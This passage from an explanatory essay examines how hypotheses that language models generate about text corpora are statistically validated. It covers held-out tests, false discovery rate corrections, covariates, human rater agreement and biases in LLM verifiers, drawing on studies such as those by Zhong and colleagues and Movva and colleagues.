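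Testing on fresh data has since become a standard step. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, divide hypothesis generation into four stages: give each text or image a score, contrast high scorers with low scorers, name the difference, and evaluate the result on fresh data. They suggest comparing methods by whether their hypotheses correlate with the outcome on a held-out sample, and note that researchers have made few systematic comparisons of this kind so far.

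### From 81,000 hypotheses to 13 findings

For each OpenD5 problem, the system collected 60 hypotheses about corpus A and 60 about corpus B, which makes about 81,000 over all 675 problems. The verifier checked each hypothesis on the exploration split, and a t-test compared the verifier's answers for the two corpora. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the predicate were no more common in one corpus than in the other. The system dropped every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001, which left 3,296 "discoveries", or about five per problem.

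With a cut-off of 0.001, about 81 of 81,000 tests would pass by chance even if no two corpora differed. The more hypotheses someone tests, the more will look true by chance, which is known as the problem of multiple comparisons. If the p-values were exact, chance would account for at most about 2.5% of the 3,296 hypotheses the system found, so most of them need another explanation.

The p-values are not exact, because the proposer wrote the hypotheses after reading part of the exploration split, and p-values assume that a hypothesis was chosen before looking at the data. The proposer read only a small share of the texts, at most a few hundred per corpus out of roughly 8,500. But a classifier trained on the exploration split chose many of the texts it read, so an accidental pattern across the whole split could have influenced the proposer's reading. The real number of chance findings is therefore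 probably above 81.

The test also relies on the verifier's answers. If the verifier is too likely to answer yes for longer texts, and one corpus has longer texts, the p-value can be tiny even though human readers would find no difference. More data won't help, because repeating the same mistake on more texts makes the p-value smaller.

Human raters can catch this kind of error, but they are expensive. Zhong and colleagues could not afford to check all 3,296 discoveries, so they picked 21 by hand. They chose discoveries that were fully relevant to the user's goal, represented typical uses, required no expert knowledge to judge, and were likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 samples from the validation split. Crowdworkers then judged the samples, and 13 of the 21 discoveries passed. The ratings cost about $1,500, or roughly $71 per discovery, so checking the whole list would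 have cost about $235,000.

The 13 successes are good evidence for those 13 hypotheses, and they show that the system can produce findings that human readers judge to hold up on new text. The 62% pass rate is not a reliable estimate for the other 3,275 hypotheses, because the team chose the 21 partly for being likely to pass. Even if the 21 had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

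The eight failures are also hard to interpret. The team chose the number of samples so that each discovery would reach a p-value of 0.005 if human raters found as large a difference as the verifier had. For all 13 successes, the raters found a smaller difference than the verifier had, and only eight of the 13 reached 0.005. Some of the eight failures may therefore be real differences too small to detect with so few samples. A random sample of the 3,296 discoveries, with enough ratings for each, would have given a much better estimate of how many were true.

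### A cut-off that depends on the number of findings

The 21 human checks raise the problem of multiple comparisons again on a smaller scale. If all 21 hypotheses are useless and someone accepts every one with a p-value of 0.05 or less, about one will pass. One false finding may be tolerable among 13 accepted hypotheses, but usually not among two. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule, published in 1995, therefore sets a looser cut-off when many hypotheses have low p-values. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted.

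To apply the rule:

1. Choose a false discovery rate q. Zhong and colleagues chose 10%.
2. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the p-value at rank i with the cut-off q × i / m.
4. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than its cut-off, and accept that hypothesis and every one ranked before it.

The tenth cut-off shows why this works. With 21 tests, it is 0.10 × 10/21 = 0.048. If all 21 hypotheses were useless, on average 21 × 0.048 = 1 of them would have a p-value that low. If ten hypotheses are accepted, one false finding is 10% of them.

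The table below applies the rule to the 13 published p-values. It shortens some of the predicates.

| Rank | Predicate | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mentions children or family | 0.00001 | 0.0048 |
| 2 | discusses coronavirus-related topics | 0.00010 | 0.0095 |
| 3 | argues for a path forward for immigrants | 0.00013 | 0.0143 |
| 4 | references pop culture | 0.00027 | 0.0190 |
| 5 | mentions lack of legroom | 0.0012 | 0.0238 |
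| 6 | uses positive or uplifting language | 0.0021 | 0.0286 |
| 7 | has an informal tone | 0.0024 | 0.0333 |
| 8 | involves physical activity | 0.0049 | 0.0381 |
| 9 | refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.0062 | 0.0429 |
| 10 | references violence or aggression | 0.0099 | 0.0476 |
| 11 | uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.0247 | 0.0524 |
| 12 | contains business or finance keywords | 0.0289 | 0.0571 |
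| 13 | mentions disasters and crimes | 0.0703 | 0.0619 |

The first 12 pass easily, but the 13th fails. Zhong and colleagues report that the rule gave them a threshold of 7% and 13 findings, which the calculation doesn't reproduce. The eight unpublished p-values can't explain the difference. If they are all larger than 0.0703, the 14th must miss its cut-off of 0.0667. The rule would then accept 12 findings, or at least 15 if the 15th or a later one met its own cut-off.

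The 13th finding, that ABC News headlines mentioned disasters and crimes more often in 2010 than in 2014, would pass at a false discovery rate of 11.4%, or if the team had run 18 tests instead of 21. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because this finding's validity V was only 0.03. The legroom finding and the other four that the team described in most detail still pass.

Holding back data also makes it fair to count 21 tests instead of 81,000. The team chose the 21 without looking at any human ratings from the validation split, so the earlier search could not have made these p-values look better than they were. If the team had used the same ratings for all 81,000 hypotheses, the rule's threshold for the smallest p-value would have been about one in a million, and none of the 13 would have passed.

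A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over many repetitions of a study. In a list of 12 findings, we should expect about one to be false, but we won't know which. A finding is "false" here only if its predicate is no more common in one corpus than in the other. An overly broad predicate such as "complains about the flight" can therefore pass for the same reason as "mentions lack of legroom", without counting as an error.

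### Sixty hypotheses about clicks, ratings and parties

Movva and colleagues made a larger held-out comparison in 2025 and checked every hypothesis instead of a hand-picked few. They used HypotheSAEs to generate 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets. The hypotheses were about which headlines on the website Upworthy got more clicks, which Yelp reviews gave restaurants more stars, and which speeches in Congress came from Republicans or Democrats. They kept back 4,400 headline pairs, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speeches for testing.

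A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, marked whether each of the 20 predicates was true of each held-out text. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the outcome from all 20 sets of answers at once. They counted a hypothesis as significant if its coefficient differed from zero with a p-value below 0.0025. That cut-off comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 by the number of tests. The correction keeps the chance of any false finding per dataset to 5%, and is stricter than limiting the false discovery rate.

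They ran the same test on three other methods: the 2024 Berkeley method, a topic model called BERTopic, and HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model for hypotheses and then for new ones based on the examples it got wrong. The number of significant hypotheses, out of 20 per dataset, was:

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
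| 2024 Berkeley method | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Even if all 60 hypotheses were useless, only 0.15 of them on average would pass the corrected test, so chance can explain almost none of the 45 that passed. The held-out test is therefore strong evidence that most of the predicates, as GPT-4o-mini applies them, carry information about the outcome.

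The 15 hypotheses that failed may still describe real differences. The regression tests whether a hypothesis adds anything once the other 19 are known. If two predicates are true of nearly the same reviews, the regression can't separate their effects, and both may fail even if each would pass alone. Movva and colleagues chose this test deliberately, because they wanted to reward methods for finding many different things. So although only 24 of the 60 hypotheses were significant, the other 36 aren't necessarily false, and the table doesn't rank the methods by how accurate their hypotheses are.

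The success rate also depends on how many hypotheses the researchers ask for. On the congressional speeches, 15 of 20 hypotheses were significant, compared with 33 of 100 when the team asked for a longer list. The rate presumably falls because the strongest features come first and later ones overlap more.

A statistically significant effect can still be small overall. Headlines that mentioned photographs or images were 26 percentage points more likely to win their comparison than other headlines, but this predicate alone had an AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance, which corresponds to a V of 0.02. Both figures can be right because such headlines are rare. If half of all headlines are winners, the two figures imply that about 2% mention images. The 26-point difference would matter to an editor choosing whether to mention a photograph, but the predicate does little to explain why headlines succeed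 in general.

To test whether the findings were new, Movva and colleagues added earlier researchers' findings to the regression. For the speeches, they added 300 short phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other, and 28 of the 33 significant hypotheses stayed significant. For the headlines, they added five hypotheses from an earlier study that had used human raters, and all 15 stayed significant. This tests novelty better than asking people whether a finding surprises them, although it covers only the earlier findings included in the regression.

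A description can also score well on held-out data without being useful. On the restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses together predicted the ratings slightly better than those from HypotheSAEs. But one of HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates that the reviewer gave few stars. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices, that a restaurant owner could act on.

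### Thousands of tests on a few hundred texts

Researchers with small datasets can't always spare half of their texts for testing. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, avoids this problem by using a list of possible findings that exists before anyone looks at the data. Carlson passes each text through a language model with a ready-made sparse autoencoder, records which of its roughly 10,000 features are active, and tests whether each feature is active more often in one group of texts than in the other. After these tests, another language model reads some of the texts and describes the features that passed. Because the texts played no part in creating the features, Carlson can use all of them for testing except a small share kept back to check the descriptions.

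The drawback is a very large number of tests. Carlson gives an example in which an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 features. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, a researcher would find at best all 100 real effects, plus 495 false ones (5% of the other 9,900). About 83% of the 595 findings would be false.

A Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all the false findings but many real ones too. Carlson instead limits the chance of making k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k. With k = 5 and a 5% limit, a list may well contain up to four false findings but has at most a 5% chance of containing five or more. To find the right cut-off, the procedure creates artificial results in which no feature has a real effect:

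1. For each text, calculate how far each feature's value is from that feature's average.
2. Multiply all of a text's deviations by the same random number, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and add up the results for each feature over all the texts.
3. Record the k-th largest of these sums.
4. Repeat many times, and use the value that only 5% of the recorded sums exceed as the cut-off.

Because every feature of a text gets the same random number, features that tend to be active together also vary together in the artificial results. The procedure can therefore estimate from the data how much the tests overlap, whereas the Bonferroni cut-off is set for the worst case. Further rounds can lower the cut-off for the remaining features.

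Carlson tried this on answers from a survey experiment about the causes of inflation, with 758 responses and 5,420 usable features. A Bonferroni correction gave 97 findings, while the new procedure gave 106 with k = 1 and 162 with k = 5. So most of the gain came from tolerating a few errors, and relatively little of it from measuring the overlap between tests. In a second experiment from the same study, with 673 responses, the new procedure gave only three findings with k = 1 and 17 with k = 5. A reader can be fairly confident that at least 13 of those 17 are real, but can't tell which ones.

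This guarantee differs from a limit on the false discovery rate. Suppose that four lists in five contain no false findings and half the findings in the fifth are false. The false discovery rate is the average across the lists, 10%, but anyone who got the fifth list has a much higher share of false findings. Carlson also offers a version that limits the probability that the share of false findings in a list exceeds a chosen value.

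All these guarantees are mathematical results for large samples and require k to be small. Carlson recommends checking them with a placebo test, in which the researcher assigns texts to two groups at random and runs the whole procedure. Any difference it finds must be false, so finding more differences than the guarantee allows suggests that the guarantee does not hold. The same test would be useful for systems that propose hypotheses from text. Shuffling the labels of an OpenD5 corpus pair before running the system would show how many false discoveries it makes when there is no real difference between the groups.

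Even a perfect test of a feature doesn't show whether its description is correct. For example, the second inflation experiment had three findings with k = 1, and none of their descriptions met Carlson's standard, which was to predict correctly for more than 75% of held-out texts whether the feature was active. One of these descriptions was "the word 'a/an' before 'result'". The standard is easy to meet for rare features, though. If a feature is active in 5% of texts, a description that fits no text is right 95% of the time.

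### One finding in several wordings

Proposers often produce the same hypothesis in different words. Zhong and colleagues found that their system sometimes listed one discovery twice, for example as a complaint about rude, unprofessional staff and again as one about rude, unhelpful staff. The count of 3,296 discoveries therefore overstates how many distinct ones the system found, and their metrics did not penalize the repetition.

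The problem of many hypotheses remains when autoencoder features replace proposed phrases. In one of Carlson's datasets, professionals wrote a company email with or without access to ChatGPT. The analysis found 128 differences in only 138 emails. Three of these differences were features that responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", and a fourth responded to the words "finds" and "found".

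Repetition can also let false findings through. Suppose a researcher tests 13 different hypotheses with the Benjamini-Hochberg rule at 10%, and one of them is clearly true. The next-best hypothesis then needs a p-value of at most 0.10 × 2/13 = 0.015. Now suppose the proposer wrote the true hypothesis in nine different ways, which makes 21 tests. The nine versions take the first nine ranks, so the next hypothesis needs a p-value of at most 0.10 × 10/21 = 0.048. If that hypothesis is false and has a p-value of 0.03, it fails in the first case and passes in the second. Only 10% of the ten findings would then be false, but they would make just two different claims, one of which is false.

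Chance findings can come in groups for the same reason. If one wording passes by accident, its paraphrases will probably pass too, because they are true of the same texts. The average number of false findings stays the same, but a researcher may get none in one study and several in the next. Similar discoveries can then look like independent support for each other even though they all come from one chance result.

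Both remedies for paraphrased descriptions have drawbacks. The joint regression that Movva and colleagues use doesn't count paraphrases as extra findings, but it can reject every version of a true finding. Carlson groups descriptions with similar wording after the tests and displays only the best-scoring one from each group. This makes the list easier to read, but it could group "mentions friendly staff" with "mentions unfriendly staff" and separate "complains about legroom" from "says the seats are too close together", because wording is an imperfect guide to meaning. A better method might group descriptions by the texts they are true of, then test one from each group on held-out data.

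### Trying prompts until something works

A correction for 20 tests is too weak if the researcher ran 200. Researchers can undercount their tests without intending to cheat. Someone might run a proposer, find nothing significant, rewrite the prompt, switch to a newer model and try again, then mention only the successful prompt in the write-up. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of producing a false finding, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

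Held-out data protects against this only if the researcher doesn't use the results to decide what to try next. Once the researcher writes a new prompt because a test on the validation split failed, that split has become part of the search. They then need either a third set of data or a correction that covers every attempt. For ten prompts with 20 hypotheses each, the Bonferroni cut-off would be 0.05/200 = 0.00025, instead of 0.0025 for a single prompt.

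The 2023 study involved many such choices. Zhong and colleagues wrote the proposer's prompt by hand and, because of a limited budget, did not test how much its wording affected the results. For OpenD5, they also gave the proposer example hypotheses that they had selected from GPT-3's suggestions for each problem. They checked that the discoveries they reported were clearly different from these examples, so the system had not just copied them. But a team that selected different examples might have got a different list of discoveries.

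Carlson argues that a fixed set of features leaves researchers fewer of these choices, and that they can register the remaining ones in advance. They still have to choose an autoencoder, a layer of the language model and a value for k. Carlson doubts that trying one autoencoder after another would produce a desired result, because different autoencoders tend to learn similar features. The reanalyses were not preregistered, but they take few enough resources that others can repeat them with different settings, which is a more convincing safeguard than preregistration.

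The problem with the 2022 ranking also affects the choice between several descriptions of one feature. Suppose five descriptions are each correct for 75% of texts, and a researcher scores each on 100 held-out texts. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 80%, which is too high. Carlson recommends a statistical correction for estimating the winner's performance. Scoring the chosen description again on unused texts would also work.

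### Differences that belong to something else

Held-out data offers no protection against a misleading pattern that is present in both halves. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews of each airline. The subsidiary flies mostly long routes, so 800 of its reviews are about long flights, compared with 160 of the parent's. On both airlines, 35% of reviews of long flights and 10% of reviews of short flights mention lack of legroom. The totals are:

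- Subsidiary: 280 + 20 = 300 complaints, or 30%
- Parent: 56 + 84 = 140 complaints, or 14%

V is 0.16, the same as in the real data, and would stay about 0.16 on any number of new reviews. Yet passengers on flights of the same length complain equally often on both airlines. Flight length here is a covariate, another property of the texts related to both the predicate and the division into corpora. The hypothesis is true of the reviews, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the subsidiary has tighter seats.

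The overall difference can even run opposite to the difference at each flight length. If the parent's complaint rates were 45% on long flights and 15% on short ones, its passengers would complain more often than the subsidiary's on both. But its overall rate would be only about 20%, still well below the subsidiary's 30%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If the subsidiary instead gets more complaints than the parent on long flights and fewer on short ones, the two differences can cancel out, and a system that looks only at the totals will miss both.

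Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give an example from Congress in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. Talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party, mainly because some states have much more public land than others. They adapted HypotheSAEs to handle such cases by letting a researcher name covariates in advance.

One of their methods takes each group of texts, such as reviews of long flights, and subtracts the group's average from each feature and from the outcome, so that only differences within the group remain. It then gives texts from rare groups more weight. The other method lets a feature have a different effect in each group, so it can find effects that change direction between groups.

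Xu and colleagues tested both on summaries of congressional bills with planted differences. They first planted differences in social policy and made those topics progressively rarer in one corpus. The standard method's F1 fell from 0.39 to 0.23, while the method with averages and weights stayed at 0.53. They then planted differences that changed direction in 2011. The method with separate effects scored 0.58. The standard method, which ignores the date, scored 0.36, no better than a control that described randomly chosen texts and scored 0.38.

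Each method failed on the other's problem, so a researcher has to know whether a difference might change direction before choosing between them. Labeling the sample texts in the prompt with their covariates did not consistently improve the language model's results.

They also asked two experts per dataset to rate hypotheses about real congressional speeches and mathematics lessons. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the usefulness of hypotheses that only the adjusted method had found at 3.1 on average, and of those that only the standard method had found at 2.5. Each average covers about five hypotheses, too few to show much more than that the adjustment can help.

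Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems. Upworthy randomly showed each reader one of two headlines for the same article, so neither the article nor the type of reader can explain why one headline got more clicks. But Upworthy did not randomize the individual features of the headlines. If headlines that mention surprise also tend to be longer, readers may be responding to the length.

In ordinary text collections, researchers can adjust only for covariates that someone has recorded or can infer from the text. Xu and colleagues warn that their methods can't correct for omitted covariates or turn a hypothesis into a causal claim. If few of the airline reviews mention flight length, a V of 0.16 for legroom will look the same whether the cause is the seats or the routes.

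## What human raters agree on

Most of the checks on held-out data used a verifier's answers as a stand-in for people's answers. Human judgement is the standard because a predicate is a phrase in ordinary English, and its meaning depends on how people use it. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues defined classification accuracy in terms of human judgement, and in practice used the majority vote of crowdworkers.

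By this definition, readers as a group can't be wrong about what a phrase means. But they can still misread a text, answer carelessly or bring in their own assumptions, so their ratings need checking too.

### Three crowdworkers and six answers

In the 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues, three crowdworkers judged each text by choosing from five options that ran from "Certainly Yes" (1) to "Certainly No" (0). They could also choose "Confusing/Cannot be decided", which counted as two scores of 0.5 so that it would pull the average towards the middle more than a single "Neutral" (0.5). For example, two "Certainly Yes" answers average 0.83 with a "Neutral" and 0.75 with a "Confusing".

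The workers all lived in the US and had to pass an eight-question test with at most one mistake. The questions were easy for anyone who had read the instructions, so the test screened out careless workers but did not select for expertise. They earned about $12 an hour.

The instructions' warning about the airline breakfast was meant to prevent the halo effect, in which a general impression, such as that the staff was "really nice", influences the answer to a specific question. The halo effect can create a difference where there is none. Suppose that 60 of 100 reviews in corpus A and 40 of 100 in corpus B are favorable, and that five of the favorable reviews in each corpus mention a good breakfast, so V should be 0. If raters also say yes to one in five of the other favorable reviews, they will count 16 reviews in A and 12 in B. V will then be 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 for the weakest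 of the 13 published findings. Adding raters won't help if they all make the same mistake.

### Random mistakes and rare concepts

Random mistakes make a real difference look smaller. If each rater gives the wrong yes-or-no answer with probability e, whatever the text, then on average

measured V = (1 − 2e) × true V

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) indicates how large e can be. Nine crowdworkers per image judged whether it showed clear concepts such as "lizard". Compared with the dataset's own labels, they were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, a true V of 0.16 would be measured as about 0.12.

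The same error rate is a much bigger problem for rare concepts. If 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard, a typical worker will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others, so more than 90% of the worker's yes answers will be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore take into account how rare the concept is. If 1% of images show it, yes answers from two workers raise the probability that it is present to 31%, and yes answers from three raise it to 75%, assuming the workers make mistakes independently.

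Earlier studies mostly showed raters the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so a description as broad as "animal" can get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between the concept and the neuron's activation over all images. To reduce the cost, they mainly had people rate images likely to affect the result, then corrected for that selection. Rating 1,000 descriptions cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without these methods.

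The study compared five ways of describing neurons in two image models. The best had an average correlation of only 0.19, and two recent methods based on language models scored about 0.12. The researchers think one reason is that those two methods use only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which makes their descriptions too specific.

The method that human raters ranked first also came first in an automatic evaluation, and on one of the two image models both evaluations ranked all five methods in the same order. The human ratings are more convincing evidence because the winning method and the automatic evaluation both used SigLIP, an image-matching model.

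### An expert against the system

Human ratings can also compare a system with a person. In the 2022 study of ten Wikipedia clusters, the system's descriptions had an average classification accuracy of 0.80, while the expert's had 0.77. The expert was one of the paper's authors, and wrote only one description of each cluster but picked the best of the system's five.

That choice favors the system, because someone who has already read 20 sentences from a cluster can recognize a good description and ignore four bad ones. If the accuracies of the five descriptions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best will be about 0.06 above their average. The author couldn't see the accuracies and wouldn't always have picked the best, but half of that gain would explain the gap of 0.03. With only ten clusters, chance could also explain it.

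The result suggests that the system and a person together can describe a cluster about as well as the person alone. To compare the system alone with the expert, the team could have used the system's top-ranked output, or asked the expert for five descriptions and had someone else choose from each set.

In another small comparison from the 2023 project, Zhong and colleagues wrote two to four valid hypotheses for each pair of text groups, while GPT-3 wrote four to six. About a third of GPT-3's were variations on another, which left about three or four distinct ones. In about a third of cases, the team found something that GPT-3 missed, while in nearly every corpus GPT-3 found something new. The team described these results as preliminary.

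### Five groups of raters and one conclusion

Judging whether a description is relevant to a user's goal is more subjective than judging whether it is true of a text. Zhong and colleagues tested whether telling the proposer the goal makes its hypotheses more relevant. They took 400 hypotheses that GPT-3 had written for 100 problems, half with the goal in the prompt and half without. Three of the paper's authors rated the relevance of each hypothesis from 0 to 2 without knowing whether its prompt had included the goal.

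The table gives the average ratings and kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| Quality | With goal | Without goal | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| Significance | 1.56 | 1.05 | 0.46 |
| Novelty | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

A kappa of 0.56 indicates moderate agreement. Given how often the authors gave each relevance score, two of them would agree on about 49% of the hypotheses by chance, so this kappa means they agreed on roughly 78%. Novelty probably has the lowest kappa because it depends on what the rater already knows. For example, an airline manager and a computer scientist might disagree about which complaints are hard to think of.

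The team then collected relevance ratings from crowdworkers and three language models. The last column shows the rank correlation between each group's ranking of the hypotheses and the authors' ranking.

| Raters | With goal | Without goal | Correlation with authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1.68 | 1.20 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
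| Crowdworkers | 1.56 | 1.44 | 0.10 |

The crowdworkers' ratings had a correlation of 0.10 with the authors' ratings, so they are almost no help in predicting which of two hypotheses the authors would consider more relevant. But the crowdworkers, like every other group, gave the goal-guided hypotheses a higher average rating.

Both results are possible because random errors largely cancel out in an average. Suppose ratings of single hypotheses typically vary by about 0.7 points, which is far too much to judge one hypothesis by its rating. The difference between two averages of 200 ratings would typically be off by only about 0.07, so a gap of 0.12, like the crowdworkers', would probably not be due to chance. Their gap is also only a quarter of the authors' gap of 0.48, as one would expect if many of their answers were close to random.

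Rating errors cancel out only if they don't favor one system. If the prompt includes the goal, GPT-3 might repeat words from it, and raters might mistake the repetition for relevance. All five groups could make that error, and it would not cancel out. Their agreement is therefore good evidence against a chance result, but weaker evidence against a shared bias.

The authors also rated their own system. Hiding which version wrote each hypothesis makes favoritism harder, but an author may still recognize the goal-guided ones. They relied mainly on their own ratings because crowdworkers can be unreliable, and cited research that many crowdworkers use language models for text tasks. If the crowdworkers in this study did too, some of the ratings counted as human came partly from language models.

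The OpenD5 researchers say they lack research expertise in most fields outside machine learning, and 544 of the 675 problems in OpenD5 come from such fields. In *Iterative Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (2025), three domain experts rated 100 randomly chosen hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one. The hypotheses were scientific ideas, not descriptions of datasets, but the same design would work for both.

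### Agreement as an entry test

VibeCheck, a system by Dunlap and colleagues, uses agreement between raters to decide which descriptions to keep. It describes differences between two chatbots as scales, such as formal to friendly. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, judge which of two answers is further along each scale. Each model compares the answers in both orders, and VibeCheck counts a tie if the model's choice depends on the order. It drops any scale on which the models' agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.2, because a description that two readers apply differently is probably too vague to test.

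A kappa of 0.2 is a low threshold. If both judges choose each answer half the time, it means they agree on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the published scales scored higher. In a comparison of Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, kappa ranged from 0.32 for the use of personal pronouns to 0.64 for bold or italic text.

The low value for pronouns is surprising, since anyone can count them. The use of mathematical notation also had a kappa of only 0.33 in a comparison of solutions to math problems. This may be partly because kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same. If both judges say that one chatbot uses more notation in 90% of pairs, they will agree on 82% by chance, so agreement on 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. The threshold can therefore remove a clear description of a very consistent difference.

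Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's output with differences found by people. In an earlier study by Guo and colleagues, 200 annotators each read 100 to 200 questions with answers from both ChatGPT and humans. That study produced ten differences, including that ChatGPT is more formal and expresses less emotion. VibeCheck's top ten scales matched eight of these differences. Three of the scales matched the same one, that ChatGPT's answers are longer and more detailed.

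Some of the matches are loose. For instance, the researchers matched "emphasizes seeking professional help" with the human finding that ChatGPT shows less bias and gives less harmful information. A stricter reader would count fewer than eight matches. On the other hand, one of the two differences they counted as missed was that ChatGPT sticks to the question while people stray from it. VibeCheck's full list has a scale that seems close, from strict focus on the topic to irrelevant context.

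The other missed difference was that ChatGPT may make up facts. Judges can't reliably detect this unless they know the facts. In one example, a user asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens if a is negative. The correct answer is left, but GPT-4o-mini judged Llama's answer, "down", more accurate. Kappa goes up if both judges make such a mistake, and it goes down if only one knows a recent fact, even though the description is clear. Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than a comparison with human annotators, such as the one done for the GPT-4 judge in VisDiffBench.

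### One phrase, several readings

When raters disagree about what a phrase means, averaging their answers can produce a number that is wrong under every reading. For example, "mentions people" may or may not include the writer. Suppose that every diary entry in two corpora mentions the writer, while 50% of those in A and 34% of those in B mention someone else. The difference between the corpora, V, is 0 if the writer counts and 0.16 if not. If half the raters use each reading, V will be about 0.08, and adding raters will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to either correct value.

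Zhong and colleagues suggest fixing this by having a language model rewrite the predicate, for example as "mentions one or more humans". This removes the ambiguity about the plural, but it also counts the writer as a human, so V would be 0 and the real difference would disappear. "Mentions someone other than the writer" would preserve the difference. A system that clarifies predicates automatically should therefore test several readings instead of picking one.

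Descriptions by newer models can be just as hard to rate. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* includes a description of chatbot responses that use periods, commas or other punctuation marks at the end of "a sentence, phrase, or code block", "often followed by a newline". Taken literally, that is true of almost every response. A rater who assumes it means something more specific has to guess what.

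People also disagree about what counts as a difference. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found that they had no shared way to measure how much texts vary. One researcher asked whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. A predicate avoids part of this problem because it specifies which aspect of the texts to compare.

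People's judgements also depend on how they see the samples. Reif and colleagues tested a graph that merges many outputs into branching paths, in three experiments with 47, 44 and 40 participants. Participants were better at judging which of two sets was more diverse with the graph, but they identified specific differences better from a plain list. A plain list is therefore probably better for checking a predicate.

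Some predicates require knowledge that most raters don't have. Zhong and colleagues say that only a legal expert can reliably judge whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable", and that judging whether an account of a drug experience mentions psychedelics takes medical training. They excluded such cases from the 21 discoveries they had people check, so the results don't show how well the system does in medicine or law. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may also favor simple descriptions over more complex ones that require expertise, even if the latter are more accurate.

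Raters can also agree because they share a stereotype. Zhong and colleagues note that if raters associate women's activities with family, this alone could produce the finding that women's happy moments mention family more often. For example, raters might think that "I cooked a big dinner" is about family if the rest of the text suggests that a woman wrote it. All three raters might make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the rating look reliable. To test for this, researchers could change only the details that reveal the writer's sex, for example by replacing "my husband" with "my wife", and ask new raters whether the text mentions family.

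## What goes wrong when a language model does the checking

The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues had far too many hypotheses for people to check, so it relied on a verifier's answers. The harm done by the verifier's mistakes depends mostly on whether they are equally common in both corpora. If they are, they make a real difference look smaller, but if they are more common in one corpus, they can create a difference that does not exist.

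### Building a verifier

The 2022 verifier, UnifiedQA, compared two texts at a time and answered each question again with the texts swapped. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, Zhong and colleagues scored each pair as

h = ½ × (first answer − answer after swapping + 1)

A verifier that always answers yes scores ½ on every pair, which is chance level, so a general tendency to say yes can't make a hypothesis look good.

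Swapping the order of the answers is still necessary with newer models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 55% of cases overall, and in 79% for Gemma 2. Counting these cases as ties prevents a false winner but discards any real preference the model had.

UnifiedQA had not been trained to check descriptions, so the 2022 team made training data. They collected 302 predicates, had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't fit. Each training example paired a text that fit a predicate with one that didn't, usually a text written for another predicate. A text about cooking, for example, is easy to reject for "loves school". Such examples do little to train a verifier on near misses, such as a text about an earthquake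 in which nobody needs shelter.

To test the verifier, the team gave it the human-written description for each of their 54 classification tasks and measured how well its answers separated the two classes. Larger and fine-tuned versions did better, but even the best score was "much lower than 1". Inaccurate descriptions may explain part of the shortfall. The accepted description for the SUBJ dataset was inaccurate, so even a perfect verifier would have lost points there. But the verifier also had clear weaknesses, such as being less reliable than a simple rule at checking whether a message contained a hyperlink.

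The 2023 verifier, Flan-T5, took one text at a time and output whether the predicate was true of it. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned it on crowdworkers' ratings of 3,138 predicate-text pairs and used it only on problems it had not been trained on. They chose the pairs to give equal weight to those that existing models would label yes and those they would label no. Because most predicates are false of most texts, a verifier trained on this even mix may output yes too often on real data, where, for example, only one review in five might mention legroom.

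### The verifier found larger differences than people did

For the 13 discoveries that passed the human check, Zhong and colleagues published both the machine-estimated validity V′ and the human-rated validity V:

| Predicate | V′ (verifier) | V (people) |
|---|---|---|
| references pop culture | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| mentions lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 |
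| involves physical activity | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| argues for a path forward for immigrants | 0.35 | 0.16 |
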